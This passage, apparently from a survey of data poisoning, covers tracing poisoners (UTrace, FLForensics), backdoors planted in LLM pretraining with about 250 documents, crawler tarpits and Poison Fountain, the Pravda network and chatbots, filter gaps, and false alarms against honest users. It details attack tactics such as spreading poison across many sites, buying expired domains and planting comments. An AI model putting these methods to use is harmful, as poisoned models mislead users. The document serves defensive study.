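Rose and colleagues also designed an attack that makes honest users look guilty. Its trigger changes every label to a different one, such as "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "ship", so it works only if the model can still recognise cats and dogs. Unlearning an honest user's data makes the model worse at recognising them, which weakens the attack and casts suspicion on that user.

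Poison Forensics is less vulnerable to duplicated poison because it groups examples by their effect before unlearning them, so copies from A and B should land in the same cluster. Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to split the poison into two clusters. In the face-recognition test, precision and recall stayed at about 97% or higher, probably because both halves had the same aim.

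### How UTrace scores each user

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without showing each other their data. A cryptographic protocol carries out the training and the traceback. UTrace reports one score per organisation, because scores for single examples could leak information about patients.

UTrace relies on gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that example. If a training example's gradient points the same way as the bad output's, training on the example makes the bad output more likely.

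During training, the system saves the model at regular intervals, along with the gradient of every training example at each of these checkpoints. When somebody reports a bad output, the system does the following:

1. Calculate the gradient of the bad output, treating the wrong label as if it were correct, at each checkpoint.
2. Compare it with each training example's gradient, using the cosine similarity that FoolsGold uses to compare participants. Multiply each similarity by the learning rate at that checkpoint and add up the results.
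3. For each user, average the *k* highest scores among that user's examples.
4. Rank the users by this average, and flag anyone above a threshold.

In symbols, the score of a training example *z* is

score(*z*) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇ℓ(θₜ; *z*), ∇ℓ(θₜ; *z*_bad))

where θₜ is the model at checkpoint *t*, ηₜ is the learning rate, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error.

This solves the problem of A and B. At a given checkpoint, the score of A's examples depends on which way they push the model. B's copies don't change that, so both users get high scores.

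Step 3 matters because most of an attacker's data may be clean. Suppose a user supplies 5,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.8, and the rest score 0. The average over all the examples is 0.008, too low to notice, but the average of the top 32 is 0.8.

UTrace is sensitive to the choice of *k*, however, and a company can't tune *k* for an attack it doesn't yet know about. In one test with four poisoners, UTrace caught nearly all of them with *k* at 32 but fewer than 40% with *k* at 64.

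Saving full gradients would take too much space. UTrace saves only the gradients for the model's last layer or two and multiplies them by a random matrix, which shrinks each gradient to as few as eight numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between them. The company can then trace an attack even after the contributors have deleted their data.

### How well UTrace worked

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on photographs, pictures of clothing, film reviews and malware. They usually divided the data among ten users, of whom one to four were malicious. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag only 0.1% of users when an unpoisoned model made an ordinary mistake.

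The paper gives the number of attacks as ten, though some have several versions. The table shows the share of malicious users that UTrace and approximate unlearning each caught when there were one or four malicious users.

| Attack | UTrace, one | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | | | | |
| Visible trigger | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Visible trigger with noisy labels | 99% | 95% | 22% | 0% |
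| Trigger that changes every label | 100% | 78% | 79% | 19% |
| Mislabelling of similar images | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Hidden trigger, correct labels | 35% | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| One target image, correct labels | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| **Clothing** | | | | |
| Flipped labels | 92% | 45% | 58% | 1% |
| **Film reviews** | | | | |
| Odd pairs of letters | 83% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 85% | 86% | 5% |
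| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 94% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| **Malware** | | | | |
| Trigger in random features | 33% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Trigger in influential features | 100% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

UTrace was usually much better than unlearning at catching users who colluded. In the attack that used a fixed sentence in film reviews, both methods caught every lone poisoner, but with four poisoners UTrace caught 81% and unlearning caught none. UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of honest users in the ten-user tests. Unlearning wrongly flagged 2.5% in the test with one poisoner and a visible trigger, about 25 times the intended rate.

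Unlearning, however, did better than UTrace against the hidden trigger, where the attacker alters images slightly and leaves their labels correct. UTrace also caught a smaller share of poisoners as their number grew, even though it doesn't depend on removing users one at a time. One probable reason is that the threshold applies to standardised scores, so a user stands out less when three others also score highly.

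UTrace's ranking was often much better at identifying poisoners than its list of flagged users. When four poisoners attacked one target image, UTrace flagged none of them, but the user at the top of its ranking was always malicious. A company could investigate the highest-ranked users by other means, even if their scores are too low to justify an accusation.

In UTrace, Rose and colleagues assume that poison pushes the model directly towards the bad output, though they acknowledge that an attacker might find poison that works indirectly, by changing how the model interprets its inputs. They also assume that most users are honest and that nobody invents a bad output to frame someone. They suggest cryptographic safeguards against false reports, which would matter for a public chatbot because anyone can complain about an answer.

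All of these tests used models that choose a label. UTrace's calculation could in principle trace a chatbot's answer too, but the experiments don't show how well that would work with millions of users. Many users cast only one or two votes, so averaging their top 32 scores would make no sense. If *k* were 1, an honest person who upvoted the false headline would score as highly as an attacker who cast the same vote.

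### Tracing updates in federated learning

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* introduces a similar method called FLForensics. The server saves the participants' updates from some training rounds and calculates how much each participant's updates contributed to the bad output:

*s*ᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *g*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *x* is the misclassified input, *y* is the wrong label, *w*ₜ is the shared model, *g*ᵢ(*t*) is the participant's update and αₜ is the learning rate. A positive score means the updates made the wrong answer more likely.

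This score alone would make some honest participants look guilty. If the model mistakes a marked picture of a dog for a cat, anyone with many genuine cat pictures will have pushed the model towards answering "cat". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, *s*′, for a random input with the same label. Participants with many cat pictures should score highly on both, but attackers should score highly only on the marked picture.

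The server groups participants with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average *s* is positive. It then flags each group whose ratio of *s*′ to *s* is at or below the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose the server keeps two groups of equal size. The attackers average 10 on *s* and 2 on *s*′, and the cat owners average 8 on both. The attackers' ratio is 0.2, the cat owners' is 1, and the combined ratio is 10/18, or about 0.56, so the server flags only the attackers.

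The researchers tested three attacks on five datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. In every test, FLForensics classified at least 95% of participants correctly, wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones, and missed at most 12.5% of the attackers. In one series of tests, it still caught 95% of the attackers when they made up 40% of the participants, so spreading the attack across many accounts gave them little protection.

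Attackers could hide by poisoning only some rounds, but this weakened the attack. When each attacker sent poison in a random fifth of the rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, and the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 20%.

The rule for flagging groups can wrongly flag participants when poison didn't cause the bad output. At least one group's ratio must be at or below the combined ratio, so the server will flag somebody whenever any group has a positive score. In a test where the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics flagged an eighth of the honest participants and none of the attackers. The researchers suggest first checking whether *s* and *s*′ are similar in every suspicious group, and treating the error as an ordinary mistake if they are.

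FLForensics also needs each participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide. Storing them took about 15 GB for 100 participants and a small image model, so a company with millions of phones would probably have to save updates from only a sample of them.

### Removing the poison

Traceback shows whose data contributed to an error, but not whether they meant to cause it. A company should therefore look at the suspect's record before acting, especially if the suspicious input is a single vote.

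The company should also look for A's accomplices before repairing the model. If it removes A's data but leaves B's, the retrained model may repeat the same false claim. Accounts that share A's targets, timing or devices should be reviewed again, even if their traceback scores were too low to flag. Suppose a score is 20 times as likely for a poisoner as for an honest user. If only one user in a thousand is a poisoner, a user with that score has about a 2% chance of being one. But if half the accounts linked to A are poisoners, the chance for a linked account with that score is about 95%.

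Deleting the poisoned inputs keeps them out of later training runs but doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The most thorough repair is to retrain without them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* tested this after FLForensics had found 18 of the 20 attackers. Retraining without the participants it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised the model's ordinary accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%.

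This is encouraging, but it is a single test of a fairly weak attack. It also doesn't show how often a model trained without the poison would make the same errors, so the remaining 5.6% may come from the two missed attackers or from ordinary mistakes.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation, and in Shan and colleagues' experiments it nearly eliminated the model's confidence in the wrong answer. They used it only to find the poison, though, and checked its effect on the output under investigation. A company would also need to test other inputs containing the trigger and make sure that the model still worked normally.

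Some evidence suggests that the poison a trace misses is less harmful than the rest. Shan and colleagues repeated an attack on face recognition, which used eyeglasses as the trigger, without the poisoned photographs their system had missed. The attack's success fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned photographs at random. But this shows only that the attack worked without the missed photographs while the others were present. As with A and B, the missed poison might still do harm after the company removes everything else.

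The company should therefore test whether the repaired model still produces the original bad output or variations of it. If it does, the company can run another trace on that model. The company should also keep a note of the confirmed poisoning in each culprit's record after deleting the inputs, or the next check of that user's history will find nothing wrong.

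## Coordinated websites in crawled training data

Before training a chatbot on users' votes, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. A program called a crawler follows links and copies the pages it finds, and dataset builders filter the copies. Many builders start with Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training dataset.

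In crawled training data, the contributor is a website. It has no account, so its record consists of the domain's earlier pages, its registration details, the server that hosts it, the sites it links to and any text it shares with them. Much of this is public, and the Internet Archive keeps old versions of many pages, so outsiders can investigate a website in ways they can't investigate a ChatGPT account.

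A domain, like an account, can change hands and keep its old reputation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. A page can also contain comments from people unconnected to its owner.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor in them. Each poisoned document was the opening of an ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The models learned to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

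The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share over 20 times smaller. The attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share. The same was true when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that included a trigger.

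One small website can hold 250 pages. An attacker with 50 sites would need only five pages on each, and a builder who checked each domain separately would find just five odd pages, which is not unusual. Crawling more of the web doesn't dilute the attack much, and it gives the attacker more places to put the pages.

The result may not apply to false claims about well-known events, which, unlike a made-up trigger, have to compete with accurate reports. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data.

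Graf and colleagues did test the effect of later training, using poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest, poison amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions lowered this to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the poison. Most of the effect had gone, and larger models generally kept less of it. Even this small share of the training data was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short questions and answers. The figure of 250 is therefore not a good guide to how much poison it takes to change a chatbot's opinions.

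### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Some people who object to AI companies copying their work have built tools to interfere with crawlers. A tarpit traps the crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, instead generates plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for these tools' output. Reddit users had disclosed eight public addresses that served it, and the crawls from January to June 2026 included three of these addresses with their generated pages intact.

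| Source | What it serves | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Fresh text or code for every request | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | Different random prose at each address | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | A small pool of pages under many addresses | 179 | 55 |

That makes 564 distinct documents. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so the count shows that crawlers store such pages but is weak evidence of how widely other site owners use the tools. It also isn't comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, because those were all meant to train a model on the same trigger, while a tarpit's pages contain unrelated nonsense.

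At least one page of the Nepenthes maze ended up in FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web pages for training language models. Two crawls in 2025 had captured 36 pages of the maze, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them in the parts of FineWeb that came from those crawls. The page contained the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

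Poison Fountain's code was much harder to filter. Three researchers checked 164 samples by hand and found that 66.5% had defects, such as invented functions or broken logic. In one sample, the program recorded a value as missing whenever it was present. Yet the public filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the filter removed almost none of the errors.

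This test assumes that somebody uploads the code to GitHub, because StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories instead of web pages. A tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it provides no comparable figure for mistakes in honest programmers' code. Nobody trained a model on this material, so how much harm it would do is unknown.

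### Why filters miss it

Public pipelines mostly check whether a page looks like decent text, which doesn't establish whether its content is accurate. They test the page's language, length and repetition, and some add a classifier trained to recognise quality.

Whether a page passes a training-data filter can depend more on small details of format than on whether the text makes sense. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's tarpit with their own random text, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed without the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

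Poison Fountain's prose passed filters less often than its code did. FineWeb's filters accepted 13.0% of the prose, and those of C4, an older dataset, accepted 50.8%. The pipeline for a third dataset, DCLM, accepted only 0.1%, but it also rejected nearly 99% of pages that FineWeb had already accepted. Most of the rejected poison failed a rule about how many words contain letters, because it was written like technical documentation, and real documentation failed the same rule even more often.

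A builder could have a language model check the content instead. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. The best model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were worst at noticing problems that required reading the whole document.

Reader comments expose another weakness of judging whole pages. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted by a bot would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages then passed Dolma 3's filters:

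0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. One who skipped pages without comments would need about 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers didn't post on real sites, some of which will block bots. But the filters did little to screen out the poison specifically. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, so whether a poisoned page passed depended mostly on the rest of the page.

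### Grouping sites by origin

If one operator runs 50 sites, a builder who knows this can pool them and see 250 odd pages instead of five. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, shows how investigators can make that connection. (It has nothing to do with the Russian news outlets called Pravda.)

The French agency VIGINUM (2024) examined five of the sites, which were aimed at readers in different countries. Their owner registered all five on 24 June 2023. The sites shared page code, outside links and a server address in Russia, and they published similar stories supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

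*Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, traced the network to TigerWeb, a web-design company in occupied Crimea. It found that TigerWeb's site used the same Google advertising code as older news sites in the network. This is strong evidence of a link because the code normally determines who receives the advertising money. A shared server address is weaker evidence because hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind one address. The older and newer sites also fetched their articles through identical software, which suggested that the same developers had built both.

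The operators continued to add domains after they were found out. Four appeared two months after VIGINUM's report, and another 21 appeared on 3 August 2024. This is the website version of whitewashing, but the new domains kept traces of the old ones. The operators later moved much of the network to subdomains of a single address, which should be easier to block because one rule can cover them all.

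These methods work less well when unrelated sites relay the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network on Wikipedia in several languages. A dataset builder who traces ownership will correctly conclude that Wikipedia is independent of the network, but won't learn which sentences rely on those links. Websites where comments are planted are victims too. Grouping them by owner would reveal no coordination, and blocking them would discard legitimate pages.

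Poison Fountain is particularly hard to detect because a participating site's server can forward a crawler's request to the service and return the generated page as its own. If 100 site owners do this, the poison comes from 100 domains that have different owners and perhaps years of legitimate pages.

The methods for comparing accounts rely on similarities between them, but these pages may have no distinctive text in common. Zhang and colleagues looked for strings that would identify Poison Fountain's output elsewhere, but every defect they had confirmed by hand appeared only once in 2,000 responses. The phrases that recurred were mostly real names and standard passages, which also appear on legitimate pages.

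The builder could still detect a suspicious site without finding a second one. If a bakery's website has published recipes for ten years and suddenly sends crawlers a page of programming code, the builder has reason to investigate that break from its history. The builder could also fetch the page as an ordinary visitor and see whether the site returns a recipe instead.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using what people disclose online, since Reddit posts led them to all three sites in the table. But a blocklist based on those posts would have missed two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, because no post in the researchers' data disclosed them. Those two sites had put 4,353 distinct documents into Common Crawl, 88.5% of all the tool output the researchers found there.

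### Pravda through live search

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from the web in two ways. It may find the claim on a page while searching for an answer and repeat it, which doesn't change the model. Or the model may have learned the claim from a page in its training data and may repeat it even with search switched off. People debating Pravda often confuse the two.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that these were aimed at AI models instead of human readers.

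The 33% figure doesn't separate claims that chatbots found through search from claims they learned in training, and NewsGuard's own summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". The figure also depends heavily on the questions asked. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

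In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 8%, nearly all of them answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four answers used the sites to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and see little evidence of "grooming", the deliberate seeding of falsehoods for AI models to absorb.

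This is a useful correction to the more alarming reports, but data voids and a deliberate campaign can both be part of the explanation. An operator who wants to influence chatbots would have the most success on subjects nobody else covers, so finding the effect there isn't evidence against a deliberate campaign. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their study is much stronger evidence of how often the chatbots repeated the claims than of why they did.

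Intent to influence chatbots is hard to show. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming", wrote only of a "potential intent" to do so in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. One argument for such intent is that hardly anyone reads the sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. But DFRLab's 2025 investigation suggested a more ordinary motive of reaching more people and getting around sanctions on Russian media.

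In the most recent test, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

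NPR's questions differed from those in the earlier audits, so the results don't show whether chatbots have improved. All six chatbots could search the web, and the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for much of the models' training, so the test mainly measures live search. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in those that succeeded. Bad sources may have misled the chatbot, but a subject with few good sources would produce the same pattern.

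### Pravda through training

There is much less evidence about training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The sites give crawlers a directory of their pages, which makes them easy to copy. Forty thousand pages is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion in each monthly crawl, but it is far more than 250, and it might be most of a model's training data on an obscure subject.

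Pages can be in the archive without any model having learned from them. To test for learning, DFRLab gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. DFRLab used the version without chatbot training, which is more likely to reproduce memorised text. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't use it to test Pravda's influence.

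The same test gave mixed results for other propaganda. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times. DFRLab couldn't recover any text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Most articles from Glassbridge, a network linked to Chinese public-relations firms, are missing from the archive. Their pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so it saved the pages without the text.

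DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already compromised" training data and will almost certainly skew future answers. The first claim is fair if it means that some propaganda got into the data. The second goes beyond the evidence, because a model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily present its claims as true. The failed tests don't prove that propaganda was absent either, since a model may learn a claim without memorising any article that makes it.

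A better experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, and ask both about the network's claims with search switched off. None of the studies of Pravda described above did this. So far, there is decent evidence that the network sometimes affects answers through live search, but no direct evidence that it has done so through training.

### Source-level defences

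The simplest defence is a blocklist of web addresses, which FineWeb and Dolma 3 both use. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers went further. They excluded domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. They believe nobody had documented such filtering of Russian state propaganda before. Commercial developers give less detail. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data, but didn't explain how it judges sources.

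A blocklist works only for addresses already identified. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian group Detector Media, describes Pravda sites that copy RT articles unchanged, including the bylines, and publish them at addresses that nobody has blocked yet.

Near-duplicate removal can help with such copies, but builders use it mainly to avoid training on the same text repeatedly, and it usually leaves one copy. If the blocklist includes RT but not the site copying it, the remaining copy may be that site's. A builder could do better by keeping the text of blocked sites for comparison and closely checking any new domain that repeats a lot of it. Duplication alone wouldn't justify blocking a site, because honest newspapers also print identical agency reports.

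Removing near-duplicates doesn't catch reworded text, and the Pravda sites translate much of their material. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it removed most of the blogger's tarpit, which reused its pages, but only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. Graf and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates made no difference to planted comments, because the pages around them were all different.

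Some builders also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting could also destroy shared wording that links two sites, so builders would need to keep the original text.

Provenance records, which show where and when each document was collected, make it possible to investigate poisoning later, though they don't prevent it by themselves. Zhang and colleagues could tie the page in FineWeb to a particular visit by Common Crawl because the two timestamps matched to the second. With such records, a dataset builder who learns about a new network can find its pages and leave them out of the next dataset.

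Graf and colleagues propose using provenance earlier, by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Builders could also strip comments or filter them separately from the main article, and compare successive copies of a page to find new text. The researchers tested none of these proposals, and the first two would also remove useful discussions.

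## False alarms and other costs to honest users

Honest users vastly outnumber attackers on most products, so even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a company has a million users, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious users and flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 900 attackers and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 honest people, a precision of about 8%.

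If π is the share of users who are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every attacker would raise precision to only 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flagged users to be attackers, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be attackers. Rose and colleagues' target of 0.1% for UTrace is strict, but a system that met it would still flag about 1,000 in every million honest users.

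Running the test repeatedly also flags more honest users. If the test wrongly flags 1% of them each month and the results are independent, it will flag about 11% at least once in a year.

A second test can improve precision a lot. If the company runs another detector with the same error rates on the 10,890 flagged users, and the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, 810 attackers and about 100 honest people remain flagged, a precision of 89%. But the mistakes are often related, because someone with unusual taste will disagree with the model, other users and a simulation of honest voters.

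### Why searching for groups is harder

A million users form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If a company wrongly links one pair in a billion, it makes about 500 false links. An attacker's 20 accounts form only 190 pairs, so the false links would outnumber the true ones even if the company found every true one.

The problem gets much worse if the company treats a chain of linked accounts as one group, as SynchroTrap does. If the company has a million users and wrongly links two in every million pairs, the average user has about two false links. If these links fall at random, they will join about 80% of all users into a single group.

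Purely random links are fairly easy to filter out. At one false link per billion pairs, the chance of finding even three users who are all linked to each other by accident is less than one in a billion. A company that acts only on tightly connected groups will avoid nearly all of these errors.

Errors will still occur when honest people resemble each other for a reason. A thousand customers who share one network address form 499,500 pairs, and a test based on addresses will link every pair.

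### Raters who honestly disagree

People often disagree about whether a message is offensive. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive and 35.5% of those labelled normal. Many disputes were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, which is a judgement about severity.

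Some of this disagreement is linked to people's backgrounds. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Each post got six ratings, half of them from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Usually outsiders saw harm and members didn't, but the reverse was more common for posts about Asians.

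*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If a company treats the majority verdict of such raters as the truth, it could flag people for how they normally speak.

The effect of background isn't always large. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, describes the links between raters' demographics and their labels as "generally small". Raters further to the political right were more likely to label posts as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14. Members of a group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which looks at slurs that some members of a community use about themselves, starts from the hypothesis that even community members will often disagree about them.

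Still, a difference as large as the one in *ModelCitizens* would easily trigger a test of disagreement rates. Suppose honest users conflict with the model on 6% of labels, as in the earlier example of an attack spread over 100 accounts. One rater labels 50 posts about her own community and conflicts with a model trained on outsiders' labels 27.5% of the time. She has about 14 conflicts, while each of the attacker's accounts has five, so any threshold low enough to flag those accounts would also flag her.

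Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters can tell such people from spammers, meaning raters who don't do the task properly. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their jobs.

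The filters scored each rater, mostly by how well their ratings agreed with the others', and removed those with the lowest scores. On the workers' survey, no filter at any setting classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the three filters were more accurate than that assumption, but only slightly and only if they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. Removing more than about 5% generally pulled the average rating away from what the honest raters had said.

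The filters failed because spammers didn't answer very randomly. Most of them answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. When "No" is the usual answer, someone who always clicks "No" will agree with the crowd more often than a thoughtful dissenter. This evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spammers were lazy workers rather than attackers, but an attacker has even more reason to look ordinary.

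Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a way to keep honest disagreement while removing spam. The usual statistical models assume that each item has one correct label. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per group of raters:

1. Each rater *j* belongs to a known group, and each item *i* has a "true" label for each group *k*, written *T*ᵢₖ.
2. With probability θⱼ, the rater gives their own group's label.
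3. Otherwise the rater is "spamming" and picks a label according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option.
4. The model finds the values of *T* and θ that best explain all the labels.

NUTMEG gives a high reliability estimate (θ) to a rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a well-known model that assumes each item has one correct label. NUTMEG was still less accurate about the minority's labels than the majority's, because it had a quarter as much data from the minority.

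This is an improvement for paid raters whose backgrounds the company already knows, but it's less suitable for catching coordinated attacks. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a trainer without background information could infer the groups from how people label. But a hundred Sybils that all give the same odd answers would then look like a group with its own honest point of view.

Many dataset builders couldn't use NUTMEG anyway. A survey of hate-speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), found that more than half report nothing about who the raters were. Forty-eight of the datasets settle disagreements by simple majority, and nine throw out the disputed items. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that chatbot companies also often treat disagreement in preference data as noise when it reflects valid conflicting views.

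### People with something in common

For much of the internet, a shared network address is now a poor sign that two accounts belong together. Providers have run short of addresses, so they use equipment called carrier-grade NAT to put many customers behind a single address. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users*, an article for the internet company Cloudflare, that one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of people. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), less than 2% of active addresses in the older IPv4 system carry over 40% of the traffic. The newer IPv6 system has far fewer such addresses.

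According to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025), websites are three times as likely to limit requests from addresses that carriers share among customers, even though the traffic looks no more automated. The proportion of a country's addresses that are shared is highest in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. A company that counts a shared address as evidence of collusion would therefore flag people in those places more often, for a reason they can't control.

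Language can have a similar effect. If a model is right 94% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Swahili, a Swahili speaker who labels everything correctly will disagree with it 30% of the time. Other honest Swahili speakers will disagree with it just as often, and they will tend to do so on the same messages, so their accounts would look like a coordinated attack. Comparing users only with others who write in the same language would avoid most of these false alarms.

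A company could expect colleagues on a business account to look alike, but employees who use personal accounts at work won't have that protection.

News events can also make strangers act at the same time. In the study that traced tarpits and Poison Fountain, Zhang and colleagues also measured how Reddit communities devoted to arguing about AI reacted to the news. In March 2025, around the launch of GPT-4o's image generator and a controversy over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141%, while the share that were toxic hardly changed. A test for sudden activity would flag such a surge, although the news alone could explain it.

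In federated learning, honest participants with similar data are most at risk of false alarms. Two clinics that serve the same town, for example, may send nearly identical updates. FoolsGold's pardoning step can protect an honest participant who resembles a more suspicious one, but it can't protect two honest participants who are each other's closest match. If those two clinics are the only ones with many burns patients, discarding their updates removes most of what the whole model could have learned about burns.

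### Organised users who are open about their aim

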